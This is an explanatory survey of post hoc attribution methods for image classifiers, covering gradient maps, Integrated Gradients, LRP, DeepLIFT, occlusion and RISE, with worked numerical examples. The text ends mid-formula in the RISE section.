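# Post hoc explanation of trained models, and why it is hard when single input features, such as pixels, mean nothing on their own

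## What a post hoc explanation is, and why pixels are a poor unit for it

A post hoc explanation is an account of what a machine learning model responds to, computed after training and without changing the model. People who have to act on a model's output need such explanations. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) gives the examples of a pathologist with a tumour score and an engineer with a defect score, who both need to know which part of the image a neural network's score came from. They can't find this out by reading the network itself, because it consists of millions of learned weights.

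Post hoc explanations are easiest to follow when every input to the model is a named quantity such as age or blood pressure. An image classifier takes in some 150,000 numbers, none of which means anything by itself, and this causes much of the difficulty in explaining it.

The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. Recent work such as *PiPS* (2026) calls these models inherently interpretable, or ante hoc. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives three possible meanings of "readable": a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time; every part of the model, including its inputs, has an intuitive meaning; or mathematicians can prove things about how the training algorithm behaves. For example, a doctor can work through a short decision tree by hand, and each node is a plain phrase like "diastolic blood pressure over 150".

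A post hoc explanation takes the finished model as it is. Lipton considers it an advantage that this doesn't reduce predictive performance, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that people who already have an accurate model running may find it expensive to replace. But the explanation may not match what the model actually computes. Lipton compares this to people justifying hiring and admissions decisions after the fact by citing "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis was race or gender. An explanation of a model can be just as plausible and just as wrong, so these methods need their own tests, and some researchers would rather build readable models.

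### Gradients, attributions, local and global

A trained model is a fixed function that takes d numbers, x₁ to x_d, called *features*. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. To find out why a network labelled a picture "zebra", we can study the zebra logit alone, as a function f(x) with d inputs and one output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) starts from this abstraction, which fits a simple regression as well as a deep network.

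The *gradient* of f is the list of its d partial derivatives, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the logit would change if feature i changed slightly and all the others stayed put. An *attribution* is also a list of numbers, one per feature or group of features, but it shares out credit for one particular prediction. The simplest recipe for it needs a reference input x̃ to compare with:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), with the gradient taken at x̃.

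A feature gets a large score here only if its value differs from the reference and the model is sensitive to it. The gradient alone measures only the sensitivity. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but a person usually wants to know what makes it a car.

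An attribution is a *local* explanation, because it concerns one input. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. The difference matters a lot for a neural network but hardly at all for a linear model, which applies the same weights to every input. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map of important pixels, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can be important globally but irrelevant to a particular input, or the other way round. Kim and colleagues note that two local explanations within the same class can even contradict each other, so a person who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to go through the pictures one by one.

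### A table of patients

Suppose a hospital uses a linear risk score, a weighted sum of the columns in a patient's record, and the weight on age is 0.04 per year. The gradient with respect to age is 0.04 for every patient. If a patient is 70 and the average patient, used as the reference, is 50, the attribution to age is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. If the weight on systolic blood pressure is 0.01 per unit and her reading is 110 against an average of 140, the attribution to blood pressure is 0.01 × (−30) = −0.3. If she is average in every other column, her score is exactly 0.5 above the average patient's, which is the sum of the two attributions.

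A doctor can interpret the 0.8 and use it. She knows what a year is, that nobody can treat age, and roughly, from experience, whether 0.04 per year is reasonable. If the score is the log-odds of a complication, she can work out that the extra twenty years a little more than double the odds. She can also object to a feature that the model shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. That flaw is very hard to spot from predictions alone, but it would be obvious to anyone who saw "patient ID" near the top of an explanation.

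Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, explains that such models are readable because simple computations connect their inputs to their outputs, and because the inputs are interpretable variables, such as age, heart rate and weight. A deep network, by contrast, has layers that define long computations that are hard to follow, and its inputs are very small units, such as pixels, that mean little on their own.

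A model can have meaningful features even when its computation is too complicated to read. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, worked with large ensembles of decision trees, which nobody can read as a whole, but trained them on medical tables whose features are, in their words, "individually meaningful". One table covers 14,407 people and 79 features, and the model predicts the risk of death over twenty years. For each person they computed every feature's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which one could add the features. The result is a list of credits for age, blood pressure and so on, about as legible as the linear example above. By pooling these lists over many people, they also got a global picture, including risk factors that are rare but weigh heavily on the few people who have them. So if the features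 mean something, a post hoc method can summarise even a complicated computation in a form that a person can read.

Named columns can also be hard to interpret. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) showed feature contributions to child welfare screeners who used a linear model with over 400 features. The features were all hand-picked and worded in English, yet they caused most of the confusion and distrust. One read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Samek and colleagues, explaining a model that predicts the strength of concrete, acknowledge that "cement" is clear to everyone but "blast furnace slag" perhaps only to an expert. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) discusses a mortality score of 4 that a method had broken down into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. It argues that the sum is itself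 a black box unless someone can state what the four numbers mean in medicine and why it makes sense to add them.

These complaints are fair, but they can be fixed. An engineer can reword the column name or look up what slag is. The security analysts who worked with Zytek and colleagues found the raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them, so the remedy was to trace each feature back to its log entries. Pixels can't be fixed this way, because a pixel has no definition or underlying record to look up.

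### A photograph of 150,528 numbers

Image classifiers usually take a square of 224 by 224 pixels as input, which Danese and colleagues still use as their reference size in 2026. That square has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the input has 150,528 features.

The red value at row 112, column 112, near the centre of the image, might belong to a dog's ear in one photograph, a patch of sky in another, and a letter on a shop sign in a third. It could be 0.61 in all three. Even if we computed the average red value at that position over a million photographs and found that this one was 0.2 above it, we still would not know what the pixel shows.

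If the whole picture is shifted one pixel to the right, every coordinate takes the value of its left-hand neighbour, but a person sees no difference. If each value in the patient's record is moved one column along, a woman of 70 with a systolic pressure of 110 becomes a woman with a systolic pressure of 70, which is an emergency. The column "age" means age in every row of the table, which is why a weight of 0.04 can mean something. Pixel coordinates have no such fixed meaning.

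*Dataset2Vec* (2019) treats a table as a set of columns because their order doesn't affect what the table means. If blood pressure is moved before age, along with its heading, no information is lost. Reordering the pixels of a photograph turns it into coloured noise, because its meaning depends on how the pixels are arranged. The features of a table also tend to come in different units, such as years or millimetres of mercury, whereas pixels differ from one another only in position, and *Tabular Data* (2021) classes them as homogeneous features.

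Pixel attributions are hard to understand partly because they contain so many numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of weighted features, even when every weight can be inspected. If the zebra logit for a photograph is 12 points above its value for the reference image, and an attribution divides those 12 points among 150,528 features, the average share is about 0.00008. But long lists are manageable when their entries have names. The largest table that Lundberg and colleagues used has 2,185 features, for predicting how long a hospital procedure will take, and a surgeon could read the top ten and ignore the rest. Reading the top ten pixels of a photograph wouldn't help in the same way, because they are just ten coloured dots.

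Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of two vector spaces. The model's state is represented in a space whose axes are things like pixel values and neuron activations, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. Interpreting the model means finding a function from the first space to the second. That function is close to trivial for a good medical table, because its designers chose columns that people already had concepts for, but for images somebody has to construct it.

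### In what sense an image is interpretable

Some researchers treat images as a kind of input that people can interpret. Lipton remarks in passing that deep networks work on raw or lightly processed inputs, so their features are at least "intuitively meaningful", unlike the heavily engineered features that linear models often need. Montavon and colleagues build this idea into their definitions. They define an *interpretation* as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a class the network predicts, into a domain that a human can make sense of. Images and texts qualify because a person can look at an image and read a text, but abstract vector spaces and sequences of undocumented symbols do not. They define an *explanation* as the collection of features of the interpretable domain that contributed to the decision in a given example.

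Someone who can make sense of a whole image may not be able to make sense of its individual pixels. Interpretation, as defined, requires only the whole image, since a person shown a complete picture representing the class "boat" can judge whether it looks like a boat. But an explanation selects and scores individual features, so she must be able to make sense of those too. That is a fairly safe assumption for text, because a highlighted word usually means something on its own, but it fails for images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Cambridge course, lists first among the problems with feature attribution that low-level features such as pixels are not always semantically meaningful.

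People can interpret pixel scores only by viewing them as a *heatmap*, drawn in the layout of the original picture. When a bright patch covers a dog's ear, the reader has to recognize the ear, because the method produces only a few hundred scores and their positions.

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid assuming that each part of a meaningful input is meaningful on its own by describing every input in two ways. The model uses x, a list of d numbers. The human reader gets x′, a shorter list of zeros and ones that mark whether things she can recognise are absent or present. For a text, the entries in x′ can stand for words, even if the classifier uses word embeddings. For an image, they stand for *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The units of the explanation can therefore be chosen separately from the units of the model's input.

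### What the methods return

Surveys often sort post hoc methods by whether they need access to the network's gradients or inner activations, or only need to feed it altered inputs. When single features mean nothing on their own, it is more useful to sort the methods by the kind of explanation they give the reader.

Many post hoc methods return a score for each pixel. They simplify the computation by replacing a deep network's output with a sum or ranking over the inputs, but they don't make the inputs any more meaningful. Montavon and colleagues recommend adding up each pixel's three colour scores before drawing the map, which reduces 150,528 scores to 50,176 for a 224 by 224 image.

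Pooling can continue until each region has a single score. Danese and colleagues divide a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and estimate 256 effects. On larger images, they split the patches that matter into smaller ones. They apply a version of this method to microscope slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, where scoring single pixels would be absurd. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, looked for a part of the image large enough to preserve the model's prediction, and over six datasets their measures worked better on superpixels than on pixels. A person can recognise a region, but it still has no label, so a striped patch of hide could matter for its stripes, its colour or its outline.

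Concept methods return a score for a named idea. In Kim and colleagues' method, a user collects example pictures of stripes, finds the direction in one of the network's inner layers that separates them from random pictures, and measures how often a step in that direction raises the zebra logit. This gives one score for "striped" across the whole zebra class, but doesn't show where the stripes are in any image. *ConEx* (2026) combines such concepts with relevance scores for the input to also show where the concept appears.

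Other methods return whole images rather than scores. Some synthesise an image that makes a class score as high as possible. According to Montavon and colleagues, the simplest version of this produces mostly grey images with a few edges and colour patterns in strategic places. Others retrieve images that the network represents similarly to the input. In Lipton's example, the explanation for classifying a tumour as malignant is a set of other tumours that it resembles. The reader can take in these images at a glance, but has to work out which of their shared features influenced the model's output.

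## Gradient and relevance propagation methods

Running the network backwards once scores every pixel with the least computation. Training already uses a backward pass, called backpropagation. It starts at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule, computing the derivative of the output with respect to each earlier quantity. Training uses the derivatives for the weights. If the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the input, one pass gives the whole gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels. Most of the methods below start from this backward pass, and researchers devised nearly all of them to fix a fault in an earlier method.

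### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the linear case. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given photograph x₀ it behaves roughly like a linear model:

f(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w is the gradient of f at x₀.

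A gradient saliency map uses w, the derivatives of a class's score with respect to the input values, as the list of weights. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. A small change to a bright pixel therefore moves the score a lot. The score used is the logit, not the probability, because the probability of "zebra" can also rise when the score for "horse" falls.

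They tested the maps in a competition to locate objects, using a network trained only on image labels, without object locations. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, and a colour segmentation algorithm filled in the rest. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. This is a respectable result for a method that needs only a single backward pass to produce each map. But they explain that they needed the segmentation step because the map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

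As the car detector in the last section showed, the gradient indicates only which changes would make an image more or less of a car. Montavon and colleagues point out that if each pixel's score is its squared derivative, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function f is at that point. They don't add up to f(x), here the car logit, so they can't explain why the logit is 12 and not 3.

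### Saturation, and gradient times input

The gradient can even be zero for the one feature that produced the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose x is the amount of stripe in a picture, and a stripe detector's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, and all of it is due to x, but the gradient is 0 because slightly more or less stripe would not change the output. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require *sensitivity*, which means that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

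*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This accounts for how much of the feature is present, but the attribution here is still 2 × 0 = 0. The method from the last section, which takes the gradient at the reference point, overestimates the change instead. At x = 0 the gradient is 1, so the attribution is 1 × 2 = 2, twice the actual change.

There is one class of networks for which gradient times input does add up. If a network uses only ReLUs and weighted sums, with no constant terms (called biases), then making the input t times as large makes the output t times as large: f(tx) = t f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

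Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

This result does not apply to the saturated example because of its two constant 1s. Even when the attributions add up to the right total, a small change in the input can shift credit abruptly between features. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1), gradient times input gives the first feature 1.01 and the second 0. At (1, 1.01), it gives the first 0 and the second 1.01. The output is the same and the inputs are nearly identical, but all of the credit has moved from the first feature to the second.

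### Integrated Gradients

If the gradient is uninformative at the input itself, we can look at it elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x̃ to the input x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + α(x − x̃)) dα.

For images the baseline is usually black, so α sets the brightness, and the method averages the gradient over versions of the photograph from black to its original brightness. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient at 2α is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

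This wasn't luck. Let g(α) be the model's output at the point α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + α(x − x̃)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x̃). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. So the attributions add up to the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, that feature's attribution is the whole difference in prediction.

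In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the total and add steps if it is off.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so different integration paths can satisfy it and still divide that sum differently among the features. For f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight-line path attributes ½ to each feature. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ attributes 0 to x₁, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0, and 1 to x₂.

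Sundararajan and colleagues have an argument for the straight line. They borrow a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, by which integrating gradients along some path is the only kind of attribution that satisfies four conditions:

- completeness;
- a score of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on;
- attributions for a weighted sum of two models that are the same weighted sum of their attributions;
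- *implementation invariance*, meaning that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values also treat such features alike, but they average over many paths. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a related point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every uniqueness theorem selects one method from a class fixed in advance.

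The method has been most convincing where each input means something on its own. Applied to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, it showed that the word "charles" was pushing the model towards yes/no, which is plainly a quirk of the training data. For a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture. For photographs of the retina, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, negative inside and positive around the edge. They took this to mean that the network was focusing on the lesion's boundary, which is a reasonable guess but relies on interpretation in a way that the "charles" result did not.

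### SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Two other methods address how gradient maps look. Gradients of deep networks vary wildly from one image to the next. Samek and colleagues fed a network consecutive video frames of a man lifting a barbell and saw the gradient fluctuate far faster than the "barbell" score. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the n gradient maps:

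R = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise.

The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The same averaging also works with other methods, including Integrated Gradients, and makes their maps look more coherent.

Sarpong and Commey explain that averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over those copies. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Many implementations take absolute values before averaging, and the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model.

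Averaging does not fix saturation. In the example above, adding noise with standard deviation 0.2 to x = 2 produces practically no samples below 1, where the slope begins, so the smoothed gradient is still 0.

The noise that SmoothGrad adds can also push pixel values outside their valid range. If values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 pushes a pixel at 0.95 above 1 about 37% of the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, puts their share at up to 12.62%, and proposes adapting the sampling.

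Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active when the image went through the network. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, ignores that and lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation imposes both conditions, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) sets out. For three units the rules give:

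| Value entering the ReLU | Signal coming back | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Many networks have pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The deconvolutional network needs a record of where each of those values came from, and guided backpropagation was designed to remove that need. *Striving for Simplicity* introduced networks without pooling layers, which have no such record. In its tests, the deconvolutional network failed completely without the record, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without it and gave cleaner pictures.

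Guided backpropagation's pictures are cleaner but not necessarily more accurate, because discarding every negative signal removes evidence against the class along with the clutter. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the method violates sensitivity because, like the gradient, it passes nothing back through a unit that is inactive for the given input. Its scores don't add up to the prediction or to anything else of interest, and later experiments with randomised networks raised doubts about whether the pictures depend much on what the model has learned.

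### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, drops the derivative and passes back a share of the prediction instead. It starts with the output score, calls it *relevance*, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of their shares among the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. The constraint is that each neuron must pass on exactly what it received. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit. If Rⱼ←ₖ is the part that neuron k passes down to neuron j, then

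Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ and Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ.

Together these make the total the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to f(x).

Conservation doesn't determine who gets what. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼ wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ) × Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k.

A neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 receives contributions of 3 and −2, which sum to 1. If its relevance is 1, dividing that relevance in proportion to the contributions gives the inputs relevances of 3 and −2. These values grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling. If the second weight were −1.4, the sum would be 0.2 and the relevances would be 15 and −14. Over many layers, this growth compounds and the relevances become noise.

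The *gamma rule* tames it by favouring positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 the weights 3 and −1 become 6 and −1, the contributions become 6 and −2, and their sum is 4. The relevances are 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. They still add up to 1. Other rules divide the same unit differently:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
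|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon: add ε = 0.25 to the denominator | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For each unit of relevance, the alpha-beta rule distributes α among the positive contributions and −β among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 so that the total is conserved. The epsilon rule avoids dividing by numbers close to zero, but conserves relevance only approximately.

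Montavon and colleagues call the theoretical argument for the last row of the table *deep Taylor decomposition*. It is based on how far the helpful input would have to fall for the neuron to switch off. With the second input held at 2, the sum 3a − 2 reaches zero when the first input, a, falls by 1/3 to 2/3. Multiplying this fall by the input's weight of 3 gives 1, so the first input gets all the relevance. Repeating this linear expansion at every neuron, layer by layer, yields the α = 1, β = 0 rule, provided that the biases are zero or negative.

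This rule also removes the jump in the explanation of max(x₁, x₂). On the small ReLU network that Montavon and colleagues build for that function, it gives relevances of 0.51 and 0.50 at (1.01, 1), and 0.50 and 0.51 at (1, 1.01). However, it can't show evidence against a class.

LRP is a family of methods, and the user has to choose a rule for each layer. Samek and colleagues favour the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and the basic or epsilon rule elsewhere. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on one network, while a deeper one needed α = 1, β = 0. They advise anyone dissatisfied with the heatmaps to try more rules and keep whichever scores best on a test of heatmap quality. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the name LRP alone doesn't specify what was computed.

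LRP is faster than Integrated Gradients because it needs only one backward pass instead of many. On the VGG-16 network, Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations a second for LRP, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients with 25 gradient evaluations. The LRP heatmaps were also simpler, averaging about 1,800 bytes as compressed image files, compared with 5,800 for Integrated Gradients. Samek and colleagues treat file size as a rough sign of how easily a person could read a heatmap.

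### DeepLIFT, and where the methods coincide

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed, also works backwards layer by layer, but it explains how the network's output differs from its output on a baseline input. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron's value changes. For a ReLU, its *Rescale* rule replaces the slope at one point with the change in output divided by the change in input.

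The saturated example shows why this helps. As x goes from 0 to 2, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the multiplier is ½. The minus signs before and after the ReLU cancel, so x gets ½ × 2 = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients but without the repeated steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues credit both DeepLIFT and LRP with stepping over flat regions in this way. That seems to give the LRP rules above too much credit. At x = 2 the hidden unit is off and contributes 0 to the output, so those rules assign the whole prediction to the constant 1 and none to x. LRP has no explicit baseline, and in networks with biases, the biases can absorb some of the relevance.

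What DeepLIFT loses is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that compute the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second, because its result depends on whether the 1 is subtracted before or after the inner ReLU. LRP also gives different answers for the two networks. The gradient does not have this problem, since the chain rule gives the same derivative however the calculation is divided into steps.

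How serious this is depends on the explanation's purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a basic flaw, because training could produce either network by chance and users would see different explanations of identical behaviour. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output might not mind that the explanation depends on the network's internals. But post hoc explanations are mostly presented as accounts of behaviour, and the objection is strong when they are used that way.

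The methods overlap more than their separate origins suggest. For a linear model, such as the hospital's risk score in the last section, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree exactly if they use the same baseline. Sarpong and Commey list two further results, which they credit to Ancona and colleagues:

- On ReLU networks without biases, LRP with the epsilon rule matches gradient times input. The worked neuron shows it for a vanishingly small ε: its gradient is (3, −1), its inputs are (1, 2), and the products are the basic rule's 3 and −2.
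- On networks made only of weighted sums and steadily rising nonlinearities, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the difference between input and baseline shrinks.

The first result means the simplest form of LRP inherits the gradient's noise. Anything LRP adds to the gradient on such networks comes from rules like gamma, which favour positive contributions.

### Transformers

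These methods were designed mainly for convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and combines information across tokens through *attention*. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image.

Gradient methods apply to language models without modification, because they need only derivatives. Integrated Gradients also remains complete, meaning that its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. In a language model, the inputs are word vectors and the baseline is usually a vector of zeros. Adding up the scores within each word vector gives one number per word.

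Sundararajan and colleagues warned against reading attention weights directly instead of using these methods in an older kind of translation model, because a word could also influence the output through the network's memory. Transformers have a similar bypass, since skip connections carry each token's vector round the attention layer.

LRP and DeepLIFT need new rules for attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving 2. Gradient times input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value, so the relevance adds up to 4 instead of 2, which violates conservation. One repair is to treat the attention weight as a constant and send all the relevance to the value. This restores the total, but the explanation leaves out how the input determined which patches the network attended to. Another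 is to give each factor half the relevance, which keeps that information but requires a further rule for the softmax, the function that computes the attention weights.

Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They rescale a token's vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result. The derivative along the vector's direction is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input summed over the vector, which means all the relevance passing through the layer disappears. Treating the scaling factor as a constant solves this. Montavon and colleagues describe a precedent in convolutional networks, where Bach and colleagues ignored the normalisation layers on the backward pass.

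Samek and colleagues mention an extension of LRP to the attention units of a translation system. Sarpong and Commey write that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are no longer equivalent once a network contains attention.

### Newer paths for Integrated Gradients

Much of the recent work keeps Integrated Gradients but changes the path from the baseline to the input. The original straight path brings in every detail of the photograph at the same rate, so fine texture and noise are present from the first step, and deep networks respond erratically to both. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. Other methods use a separately trained image generator to keep the intermediate images realistic.

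Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a standard piece of matrix algebra, the singular value decomposition. It writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each with a number σᵢ for its strength. In photographs the strong patterns tend to be large shapes and the weak ones texture and noise. The path fades in the strong patterns first. Pattern i starts to appear at the point

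sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

along the path and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ is the largest strength and ω sets how much the patterns overlap. With their setting of ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern fades in between 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1 the method becomes ordinary Integrated Gradients.

They compared it with nine other methods on three image datasets. Their main score measures how much higher the model's confidence is when the top-ranked pixels are added first than when they are removed first. These are some of the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

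| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The gain over the straight line is large and takes little extra time (1.21 seconds per image against 1.05). The gain over blurring is much smaller. But with ResNet18, blurring did better on pictures of pets (0.546 against 0.521), and two of the other methods did better on flowers. All three networks in the table are convolutional, so the results are weak evidence about transformers.

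The new path satisfies completeness, as the straight line does, so only tests like these can support choosing it. Kim and colleagues prove that the path reveals the image difference with the smallest squared error for a given number of patterns, but they point out that this doesn't make the attributions faithful to the model. In a small trial on text, the method came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only when the overlap was large, which suggests that fading in the strongest patterns first helps mainly with images.

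## Perturbation and surrogate methods

Perturbation methods change part of an image, run the model again and measure how its scores change. Someone who can only send images to the model and read its scores can therefore use them, unlike gradient and relevance methods, which need the network's weights and activations.

They also handle the simplest kind of saturation. In the stripe example from the last section, the gradient at x = 2 was 0, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which correctly shows that the output depends on x. However, hiding a single pixel of a photograph usually changes almost nothing, so these methods have to hide many pixels together.

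### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the object's surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, and repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole image.

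When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label fell sharply. If a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the inner channel with the strongest response was reacting to text on the bodywork, but the prediction depended mostly on the wheel. A strong response inside a network can therefore have little effect on the final answer, and occlusion can reveal this because it measures how the answer changes.

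The score for a region Q is a subtraction:

R(Q) = f(x) − f(x with Q covered).

A heatmap then shows the falls, with the largest brightest. As with gradient maps, the logit is a better choice for f than the probability. Suppose the zebra logit is 12 and the only rival class has a logit of 0. Covering the zebra's head might halve the zebra logit to 6, but the probability would still be 99.75%, so a map based on probability would show almost no effect.

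Bau considers occlusion useful and intuitive, but points out that the shape of the mask is arbitrary. The size matters too, because a small square may leave enough of an object visible for the model to recognise it, while a large one can't separate the effect of an ear from that of an eye. The next section covers the problems with choosing the square's colour.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide several parts of the image at once, at random, and average the results. They draw a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with probability ½. They then enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random number of pixels and multiply the image by it, so that the dropped parts fade to black. After N such masks, the score of pixel i is

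Sᵢ = (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(i),

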